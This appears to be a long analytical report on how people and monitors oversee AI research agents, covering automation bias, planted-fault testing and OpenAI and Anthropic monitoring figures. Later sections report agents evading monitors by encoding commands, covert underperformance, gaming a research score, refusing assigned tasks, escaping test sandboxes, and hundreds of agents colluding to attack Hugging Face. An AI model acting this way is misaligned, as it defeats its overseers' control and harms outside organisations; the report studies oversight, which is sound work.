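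Deciding first isn't a complete defence. In the Anthropic experiment, participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against them. The AI system in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave advice, whereas Claude Code could answer objections and was doing most of the task. Ruth could better protect a first opinion by writing it down, along with her reasons if she later changes it, though she can hardly form one on a 300-page transcript without a summary.

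### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying this problem in pilots and plant operators long before AI agents existed. The standard review is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). In their account, people with automation bias let an aid replace their own careful search for information, which leads to errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the aid gave no warning.

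If Ruth believes a false statement in the summary that nothing is wrong with the arithmetic test, she makes an error of commission. She also risks errors of omission if she never considers the 2,940 unflagged transcripts. Errors of omission are harder to notice because she has nothing to disagree with when the monitor raises no flag.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. Instructions and training didn't reliably prevent it. Complacency, a related problem in which people monitor an automated system too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Ruth is a typical case, because she has other work and only Friday afternoon to review her flags.

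The best evidence on experts comes from mammography. Computer-aided detection programs mark areas of a breast X-ray that might be cancer, and a specialist then decides whether to call the patient back, much as a monitor flags cases for an overseer. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), which Requarth mentions, reports on 50 professional readers. The six most skilled readers' detection rate on 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with the aid. The other 44 readers' detection rate on 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked, was 1.6 points higher with it.

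The program helped most where readers needed it least, and skilled readers probably did worse with it because they took an unmarked area as evidence that nothing was there. However, the result rests on only six readers and 15 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about three points to 26. The average effect across all readers did not show the skilled readers' loss, so a laboratory that measured only its reviewers' average performance with a new monitor might not notice that its best reviewer had become worse.

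In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

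These figures probably don't carry over exactly to AI research. A radiologist looks at the whole image and can find the cancer without the program. Ruth often sees only a condensed report, so she has less evidence for checking a wrong suggestion. She can, however, ask for more evidence or rerun an experiment, and she has hours rather than minutes for an important case. Radiologists also sometimes learn later which patients had cancer and can correct their habits, while Ruth may never find out about a flaw she let through.

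### Rare targets

Most of what Ruth looks at is fine, which creates another problem for her, unrelated to bad advice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied only how often a tool was present.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools that people missed |
|---|---|
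| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People who rarely find what they are searching for stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. This is usually sensible, because a rare target probably isn't there, but it is dangerous when the target is a bomb or a tumour.

The effect is hard to remove. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more willing to report a target, and most failed. A short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did work. Afterward, people stayed more willing to report a target for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. They didn't get better at telling targets from harmless objects, so they also raised more false alarms.

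This is another argument for the second filter in Ruth's laboratory. About 0.9% of the monitor's flags were real, and the filter raised that to about 13%. If transcript reviewers reacted to rarity as Wolfe's volunteers did, they would miss around 30% of the bad cases without the filter and perhaps 15% with it. The team would catch 5.4 of the ten bad transcripts each week instead of 4.4. But the filter also removes the easiest false flags, so the remaining good cases look more like bad ones, which could cancel some of the gain.

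Random audits would be affected most, because a reviewer who might not find a bad transcript in an entire career would have a strong reason to skim. A clean audit would therefore be even weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

The exact percentages are only a guide, because searching a picture takes seconds and Ruth's investigations take hours. Encouragingly, she can follow a chain of evidence instead of relying on a glance. But the effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half of the patients had cancer, they missed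 12%.

In that second session they also knew they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Either way, a test with many planted faults would have made this screening service look much better than it was.

### Planted faults in airports and laboratories

Airports avoid this problem by hiding the test in ordinary work. The fictitious weapons appear in X-ray images of real bags. After the screener calls for a search or lets the bag pass, the software reveals the test and records the result.

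This measures detection during a shift with a normal pace and queue. It also trains screeners, because it makes targets less rare and gives immediate feedback, two changes that also helped Wolfe's volunteers. Its weakness is the collection of pictures. Screeners may learn to recognise the inserted images rather than weapons in general, and the software can't imitate a weapon that nobody has thought of.

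Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories must also process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. An outside organisation typically sends five samples three times a year and scores the laboratory's answers against the correct ones. Regular staff must test these samples in the usual way and may not compare answers with another laboratory. Unlike airport screeners, however, they usually know which samples are tests.

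In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for drug-treatment clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients, so the laboratories couldn't tell them apart from routine work. Error rates across the laboratories ranged from 0% to 100% on samples containing cocaine and from 5% to 100% on samples containing morphine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

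This can happen without cheating. Someone who suspects a test expects to find a fault, so the rare-target effect disappears. They also know that somebody will notice if they make a mistake, whereas mistakes on real cases seldom get noticed. A manager may give the test to the best person on the team or allow more time for it. A score from an announced test therefore shows roughly what reviewers can do when they try hard. To find out what they normally do, the laboratory has to hide from them which cases are planted.

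Planting test cases is harder in AI research than in luggage screening. A picture of a gun fits into almost any bag, but a planted flaw has to agree with the agent's code, logs and results, or Ruth will notice the inconsistency instead of the flaw. Someone has to create each flaw by hand or check a model's attempt. Soon after Ruth answers, her manager also has to tell her that the flaw was planted, before she shuts down an experiment or reports an incident that never happened.

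Planted cases also use up reading time. If reviewers open 50 transcripts a week and five are planted, they need ten weeks to read 50 planted cases. A detection rate of 70% measured on those cases would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and a tenth of the laboratory's reviews during those weeks would have gone to planted cases.

Planting flaws at this rate also makes flaws more common, which probably keeps the reviewers more alert. The measured detection rate then applies only while the planting continues. If the laboratory stopped planting them after ten weeks because the result was good, the reviewers would go back to seeing almost only harmless cases and would probably begin to miss more of the real flaws.

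## What AI companies report about their own review

As far as Pistillo and colleagues know, no AI company has published a test like this of the people who review its agents. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how much of their agents' work the monitors read, how often the monitors flag something, and how many cases reach a person. These counts put an upper limit on how many bad transcripts the reviewers can have caught, but they don't show how many get through.

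### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its system in a March 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything an agent saw and did in a conversation, including its reasoning and the commands it ran. It grades suspicious behaviour by severity, and the more serious cases go to a person. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

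Over five months, the system escalated about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions. Many of these were deliberate tests, so there were fewer real problems. OpenAI had found agents that encoded their commands to get past a monitor, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. It had found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. By November, however, it had published an incident report titled *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*.

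The unmonitored 0.1% of traffic amounts to between 10,000 and 100,000 conversations out of tens of millions, at least ten times as many as the system escalated. These conversations came mainly from custom or local setups, so they aren't a random sample of all traffic, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would do best in such a setup. The 99.9% figure also applies only to coding. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI claims to monitor its frontier models in "most" settings, not all.

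OpenAI promises human review within 30 minutes, but that time starts when the monitor alerts staff. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor reads a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI then expects the alerted staff either to dismiss the flag quickly as a false alarm or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour conversation, almost nine hours could pass before anyone stepped in, and the agent might have finished by then. OpenAI evidently monitors some runs faster, because in the DNS incident the flag came while the agent was still working.

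A researcher on the project responded to the worry that a monitor might protect another copy of itself by saying that OpenAI reviews every conversation several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models from the same company may still miss some of the same problems as the newest one.

### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic's February risk report lists several kinds of monitoring. Staff notice problems informally as they use Claude, an automatic monitor reads records of Claude Code sessions afterwards, and other checks cover security and proposed changes to shared code. The August report also covers monitoring during training and testing, and measures that block an action before it happens.

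In its February report, Anthropic explained why its conclusions depend on such checks. It considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, it considered serious sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitored them. It rated the actual risk as "very low but not negligible". Claude then led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. By August the share was 26%. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low" in its August report because of greater uncertainty.

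In September, Anthropic published figures for two monitors on its most-used internal platform. One checks actions before they run. It examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions, according to Mint. The other checks transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. About 50 of its 100,000 weekly flags reach a person.

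These figures are closer to a measure of how much the monitors process than of "how well the actions of AI agents are overseen", which is how *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced them, presents them. If the online monitor's block rate fell to one decision in 100,000 next year, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might have become worse at recognising harmful actions. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many of the blocked actions were harmful and how many harmful ones got through. People read only about 220 transcripts a month, so they can't have looked closely at most of the 21,000 blocks unless Anthropic has another review process that it doesn't count.

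### One transcript in a million

Pistillo and colleagues use the companies' counts to estimate what share of the agents' work goes to human safety reviewers. For OpenAI, they divide the number of escalated conversations by the total. If 1,000 conversations were escalated and "tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, the share is between 0.001% and 0.01%.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, but the total can be estimated from the number of flags. If 100,000 flags a week represent two in every thousand transcripts, there are 50 million transcripts a week. If they represent one in every thousand, there are 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week, which would be between one in two million and one in a million.

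| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the company published the figures | March 2026 | August and September 2026 |
| Agents' work | Tens of millions of conversations in five months | An estimated 50–100 million transcripts a week |
| Cases sent to people | About 1,000 in five months | About 50 a week |
| Share sent to people | 0.001–0.01% | 0.00005–0.0001% |

OpenAI's 1,000 cases in five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same as Anthropic's 50, and many of OpenAI's were tests. The shares differ because the totals differ, and the two companies may not be counting the same thing, so the difference in shares is not evidence that OpenAI reviews its agents more thoroughly.

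Anthropic's transcripts appear to be short, judging by its own numbers. If the 30,000 agents at work on the main platform produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each transcript covered only about three to six minutes of one agent's time. The billion decisions in August average only about two to five per transcript. Either Anthropic counts a long run as many transcripts, or the flags come from a larger group of agents than the 30,000.

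In a week, 30,000 agents working around the clock would complete 630,000 eight-hour runs. If Anthropic does split long runs, and reviewers read the whole run behind each of the 50 cases they open, they would read about 0.008% of the total. That is roughly a hundred times the share that Pistillo and colleagues calculate, and within their range for OpenAI. People would still read only a tiny fraction of the runs, but the comparison between the companies depends almost entirely on what counts as one transcript.

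OpenAI's total dates from before its agents' working hours overtook those of its staff, so if reviewers still handled about 46 cases a week in November, their share must have fallen. For Anthropic, the description of human review comes from a risk report whose coverage ended on 15 July, as thezvi notes, while the flag rate comes from the September post. The difference in dates probably matters little, because the post also gives about 50 cases a week.

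A more serious problem is that the shares count only dedicated safety review and leave out researchers who check their own agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues say so in the body of their report, but in the summary they write only that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. If Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for human input, people must be looking at much of the agents' work. Researchers are also more likely than safety reviewers to catch unsound research, because they know what an experiment was for, while safety reviewers look mainly for misconduct. But nobody has published how much of the work researchers read, and they may rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

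Review can still be useful when people read only a small share of transcripts. In the invented laboratory, people read 50 transcripts in a million, or 0.005%, and caught 44% of the bad ones, because a good monitor and a good filter selected what they read. Reading 50 transcripts would catch a much smaller share at Anthropic's volume. If one transcript in 100,000 were bad there too, there would be 500 to 1,000 bad ones each week, and reviewers would see at most 5–10% of them, even if all 50 they read were bad.

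If only ten transcripts a week were bad, 50 readings could in principle cover them all. But the automated review would have to discard 1,999 of every 2,000 flags while keeping all ten bad transcripts, and the filter in the invented laboratory discarded only about 94% of its flags. Anthropic says in its August report that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising step, so the most demanding part of the process remains largely untested.

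Pistillo and colleagues do not calculate a share for Google DeepMind or Meta. They cite Google DeepMind's *AI Control Roadmap*, published in June 2026, as further evidence that AI monitors do most of the reviewing. They cite Meta's May safety report on its Muse Spark model only as evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Work outside the monitors' view

High coverage of one platform doesn't catch problems that occur elsewhere. In April 2026, a Claude model reached a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, gives the dates in a letter to the company. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office writes that nothing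 in Anthropic's response suggests that its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

The letter covers only what Anthropic told Congress, and Anthropic's monitoring has alerted researchers to several dangerous actions during ordinary internal work. But in the cybersecurity tests, models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company learned of it only through a search prompted by events elsewhere. This weakens any argument that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct because it monitors its transcripts. Thezvi objects on these grounds to the August report, where Anthropic argues that an agent planning something catastrophic would have to think about it so much that a monitor would probably catch it at least once.

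In that search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts it had kept and identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading 50 transcripts a week would need about 185,000 years to read them all. An automated search was practical because Anthropic knew what to look for. Daily monitoring is harder because it has to recognise problems that nobody has described yet.

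At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents. This wording shows that the monitoring had not covered some internal work before then, and still did not cover all of it. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

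For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. It built a new monitor for those tasks and modified it so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading detection. Otherwise, training might remove only the misconduct the monitor detects, just as it removes only the mistakes human raters notice. The monitor would then flag fewer cases while the other misconduct continued.

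### When a case reaches a person

In June 2026, researchers from Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a hazard analysis of human oversight. They found that review can come too late, that duties may have no named owner, and that reviewers can be anchored to the agent's explanation. The companies' figures give little information about these problems, because the companies count a case as escalated however well the person who receives it handles it.

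In a statement quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a new model has just entered internal use. This is quick enough to discover a pattern of bad behavior in a model, but far too slow to stop a run that is doing damage. Anthropic depends on its online monitor to stop such runs, and any harmful action the monitor misses could go on having effects for days.

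A company can easily overlook who is responsible for acting on a flag until something goes wrong. Suppose a flag arrives at 3 a.m. on a Sunday about a training run that has already cost millions of dollars. A rule that someone should pause the run within 30 minutes works only if a particular person is on duty, knows that the decision is theirs, and has the authority to stop another team's project. If five people receive the alert, each may assume that another is dealing with it. A company could have this problem with its most serious flags and still report an excellent median response time.

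Anchoring is harder to avoid, because the agent's explanation is also evidence. When Ruth investigates the stolen password, she may find a plausible explanation from the agent in the transcript, such as that the tests were urgent, the allowance had run out, and the password was in a file it was allowed to read. If she reads this first, she may judge whether the excuse is good enough without checking whether it is true. She could instead read the list of actions and write down what happened before reading the agent's explanation. Like other ways of making people decide first, this would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. A monitor could help by showing the actions and the explanation separately.

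### Measures that outsiders want

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common standard for what companies disclose. They propose measures of how well review works and of how many decisions companies have handed to agents. Most of these would be more informative than the current counts, but a company could improve its score on nearly all of them without improving its oversight.

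The companies' main measure of review is the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. This share depends heavily on who chooses the flaws. In the earlier example with equal numbers of obvious and subtle flaws, the laboratory caught about 60% overall but only 19% of the subtle ones. If it made 80% of the planted flaws obvious, it would catch 84% overall, even though its review had not changed. An outside organisation could prevent this by designing the flaws, keeping them secret until the test was over, and publishing separate results for obvious and subtle flaws.

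The overall score also reveals little about the human reviewers, the part of the process that Pistillo and colleagues most want to test. Ruth's manager planted 50 flaws, but Ruth opened only 15 of them and recognised ten. That is a detection rate of 67%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. To measure her work properly, her manager would have to put extra flaws directly into her queue and report that result separately from the end-to-end rate.

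Pistillo and colleagues want the flaws spread across all agent activity. Otherwise, a company could test only its best-monitored platform. Even then, the overall score can hide a gap in monitoring. If 1% of the work happens on unmonitored machines, missing every flaw there lowers the score by at most one percentage point, but an agent trying to cause harm might do all of it on those machines.

Another proposed measure is how long people take to review and fix a problem, counted from the agent's action. A company can shorten this time most easily by dismissing flags after a quick look. It could also raise the monitor's threshold so that fewer flags arrive, or treat a problem as fixed once someone has opened a ticket. If the company lets agents close flags themselves, its average may fall to seconds. Pistillo and colleagues anticipate this last problem and want companies to report such cases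 separately, with their own response times.

Average response times for flagged incidents leave out incidents that never produce a flag. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a quarter. It flags nine and fixes each in one day, but discovers the tenth by accident after 90 days. The average is one day for the flagged incidents and 9.9 days for all ten. Anthropic's April incident would be missing from the first average. Companies should also report how they discovered each incident and how long after it began.

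A rising response time can also be misleading. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat it as a warning sign, but a company that installs a more sensitive monitor will also have more flags and longer queues. It would look worse in the same quarter that its detection improved. A regulator would need to know how many flags there were and what share were real before treating the delay as a warning sign.

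### Which decisions agents make

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, to show how far agents direct the research. Anthropic's 26% is a figure of this kind, but it is an average over all the work. A laboratory with 100 equal lines of research could reach 26% if agents led about a quarter of the tasks in every line, with people involved throughout, or if agents led every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74. Because the average does not distinguish these cases, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to separately identify projects that agents lead from beginning to end.

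The ratings are uncertain. Mint reports that Anthropic based them on internal work records, including Slack messages. A message approving a plan doesn't show how long the person thought about it. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Another measure is how much computing power agents can use for experiments without human approval. This is harder to misrepresent than an automation level, because a laboratory can count chip hours. But a manager could approve a large computing budget once a year and say that a person had authorised every experiment. To be useful, the measure would have to count computing as unsupervised unless someone approved the specific experiment it was used for.

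Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model, or weakening the monitoring of agents. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not say which ones. A published list would let outsiders notice when a company removed something from it. The company could still get around its list by dividing a decision into parts. For example, if people must approve any training run above a certain size, agents could start ten smaller runs and combine the results.

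A human signature on the list doesn't guarantee that a human made the decision either. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which often belongs to whoever has the information. A director who approves a training run based on an agent's ten-page proposal has formal authority. Participants in the Anthropic experiment on statistical choices also had formal authority, and they chose the agent's side 86% of the time.

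The proposed remedy is to plant flawed proposals and count how many the responsible people reject. A director who rejected half of all proposals at random would stop half of the flawed ones, so the company must also report how many good proposals people reject. This method is hard to apply to very large training runs. A company may decide on only a handful of them a year, and its directors would notice if it added enough planted proposals to measure anything. It could test them more often on smaller decisions, but would then have to assume that they behave the same way when much more is at stake.

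Finally, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. OpenAI has begun to publish similar reports. In September it released six on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised more, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The details in such reports are useful, but ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would penalise those that look hardest. A company that reported none might have excellent controls, or its monitor might have missed the incidents.

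### Checking the companies' figures

Readers outside the companies must take nearly all of these numbers on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could examine its reasoning but not compare its figures with the company's logs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues cite this review for Anthropic's admission that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring", which the coverage figures alone do not show.

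Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators much better access, letting them work inside the company, see roughly what its own risk assessors see, and track figures such as those in the September post. An evaluator with the logs could find out what Anthropic counts as a transcript, how many blocked actions people examined, and what happened to the 99,950 flags a week that nobody read.

How much the public would learn is less certain. In November, METR published a more extensive assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. California's Government Operations Agency has since recommended that the state require companies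 to report automation levels, but this requirement alone would not make the figures easier to verify.

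## Investigations of single cases

The companies' counts show how many cases reach a person, but not what that person learns by opening one. A few published investigations give a better idea of that, some from planned experiments on research agents and others prompted by an incident. In several of them, the full record gave a different picture from a finished paper, a score or an early selection of transcripts.

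### Two research papers by agents

In mid-2026, a team led by researchers at Princeton University gave AI agents two research questions that other people had answered in unpublished papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the question without seeing the answer, and the researchers who wrote the original paper review its work as they would a conference submission. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

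One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could start subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented chips for its experiments. The agents did the engineering almost entirely without help, but the reviewers gave the papers a two and a one on a scale from one to six, both of which are rejections.

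The reviewers could tell from the papers alone that the research was poor. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. But the papers didn't explain how the agents had reached this point, so the team examined the agents' code and the raw exchanges with the model. This took over a hundred hours, two of the researchers write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

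The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. After five hours, the first had given some positive results and the agent dropped the other two. The second agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left, but it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agent could truthfully report in a summary that six approaches had failed, but a reader would need the log to see that it had tested them on small or artificial datasets, so each failure proved little.

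An AI reviewer built into the agents' setup never accepted any of the drafts it read. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited these recommendations in their final reports, so an overseer who relied on those reports could have formed too high an opinion of the papers.

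The logs were more reassuring about the agents' conduct. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a better story. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. None of these results appears in the final drafts, so a reviewer who checked only the drafts would have missed them. One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository, and a reader of the paper would have no reason to suspect that either.

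After a hundred hours of reading, the team still disagreed about why the agents had failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had reasoned badly or become stuck on their first ideas. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and the team acknowledges that it may have more readily noticed failures that fitted its expectations. Outsiders can check the logs of only one of the two projects, because the original paper for the other is still unpublished.

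A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar weaknesses, but this agent used up its $3,000 budget for model use in just over two days, while the first two agents had left more than half of theirs unspent. The first logs are therefore not enough to conclude that agents generally stop too early. All three agents did, however, manage their resources badly and run weak experiments.

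Few laboratories could review all their agents this way. The team had five runs to examine, including two pilots and the repeat, so the hundred hours averaged at least 20 hours per run. At 20 hours each, the 50 cases that reach people at Anthropic each week would need 25 full-time investigators. Most flagged cases are probably simpler than a six-day research project, but a case about whether research is sound could easily be as hard.

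### A score of 97%

The Princeton agents' work looked bad to anyone who knew the subject. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, the agents' score looked excellent, and the question was whether they had earned it. Nine agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

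gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

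Some agents had also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it every time. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others repeated training with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best, or used changes in their score to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, and when they changed the setup to prevent them, the agents found new ones.

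Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. It doesn't explain how they noticed these entries, and neither do Wen and colleagues. The score can't have been enough, since successful cheating raises it just as good research does. Testing on less familiar questions, a standard way to expose shortcuts, didn't reliably work either, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding succeeded on those questions too.

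Reading the method is a better way to find most of these shortcuts. If the code always chooses the most common answer, a reader can see that it doesn't use the weak teacher. Lucky starting points are harder to spot because the final code may look reasonable. An investigator would need the record of every attempt, or could rerun the method from new starting points. Wen and colleagues kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that the agents couldn't accidentally delete them.

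This kind of inspection was practical because people could still understand the methods. Understanding and checking the agents' ideas took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if training rewards agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the honest methods on new kinds of tasks. The best method, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. These results matter more than the 97%, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the program that calculated that score, and so could tune their methods to it.

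The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. The fuller account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a method that had recovered 78% of the gap, while another had recovered 93%. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly conclude that the best method had failed on a large model.

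Anthropic tested the agents' work more thoroughly in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). The agents tried to improve scores on several public safety tests without making the models less capable.

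The researchers then checked the best methods on safety tests they had withheld from the agents. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user, and applied the methods to models more than four times as large. According to Anthropic, the methods passed all these checks. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

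Each check guards against a different mistake. A method that exploits quirks of the public tests should do worse on the withheld ones, and a method that suits only one small model should fail on a larger one, which may have been the problem with the April trial on Sonnet. But all the checks measure how the finished model behaves in tests. They wouldn't expose a model that had learned to recognise tests, and they don't show whether the agents followed the rules during the research.

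### Three days and 15 minutes

A planned experiment has a set date for looking at the results, but a problem in everyday work may go unnoticed until somebody happens to look. Anthropic's August risk report includes a case in which Claude agents sharing a notebook refused to do parts of their task. The people running them didn't notice until a manual review three days later, according to a news item carried by the trading platform Webull.

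Like sandbagging, a refusal is easy to miss because the agent does nothing forbidden, and a summary of the finished parts can read like a summary of the whole task. If one agent records its refusal in a shared notebook, others could follow its example. For tasks that divide into clear parts, a simple program could compare the parts assigned with the parts delivered and report any that are missing the same day. Someone would still have to read the transcripts to find out why the agents refused and whether they had a good reason.

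Detection was much faster in OpenAI's DNS incident of September 2026. The flag came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it almost immediately, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

These times alone don't show what caused the delay. The reviewer may have needed that long to understand the transcript, or may have understood it at once and waited for someone with the authority to stop the run. Better tools for reading transcripts would help only in the first case. OpenAI could also pause a run first and investigate afterwards. That would have ended this episode in about 20 minutes, but it would interrupt harmless work whenever a flag was false.

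### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest published investigation concerns an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that couldn't solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

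OpenAI let three outsiders study what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

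The investigators' evidence was the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading full-time at the speed assumed earlier would need about 37 years to read them all. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

METR concluded from the record that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Without the record, the likely explanation would have been that they wanted to steal the answers, because Hugging Face held material related to the tests. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no answer to steal. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

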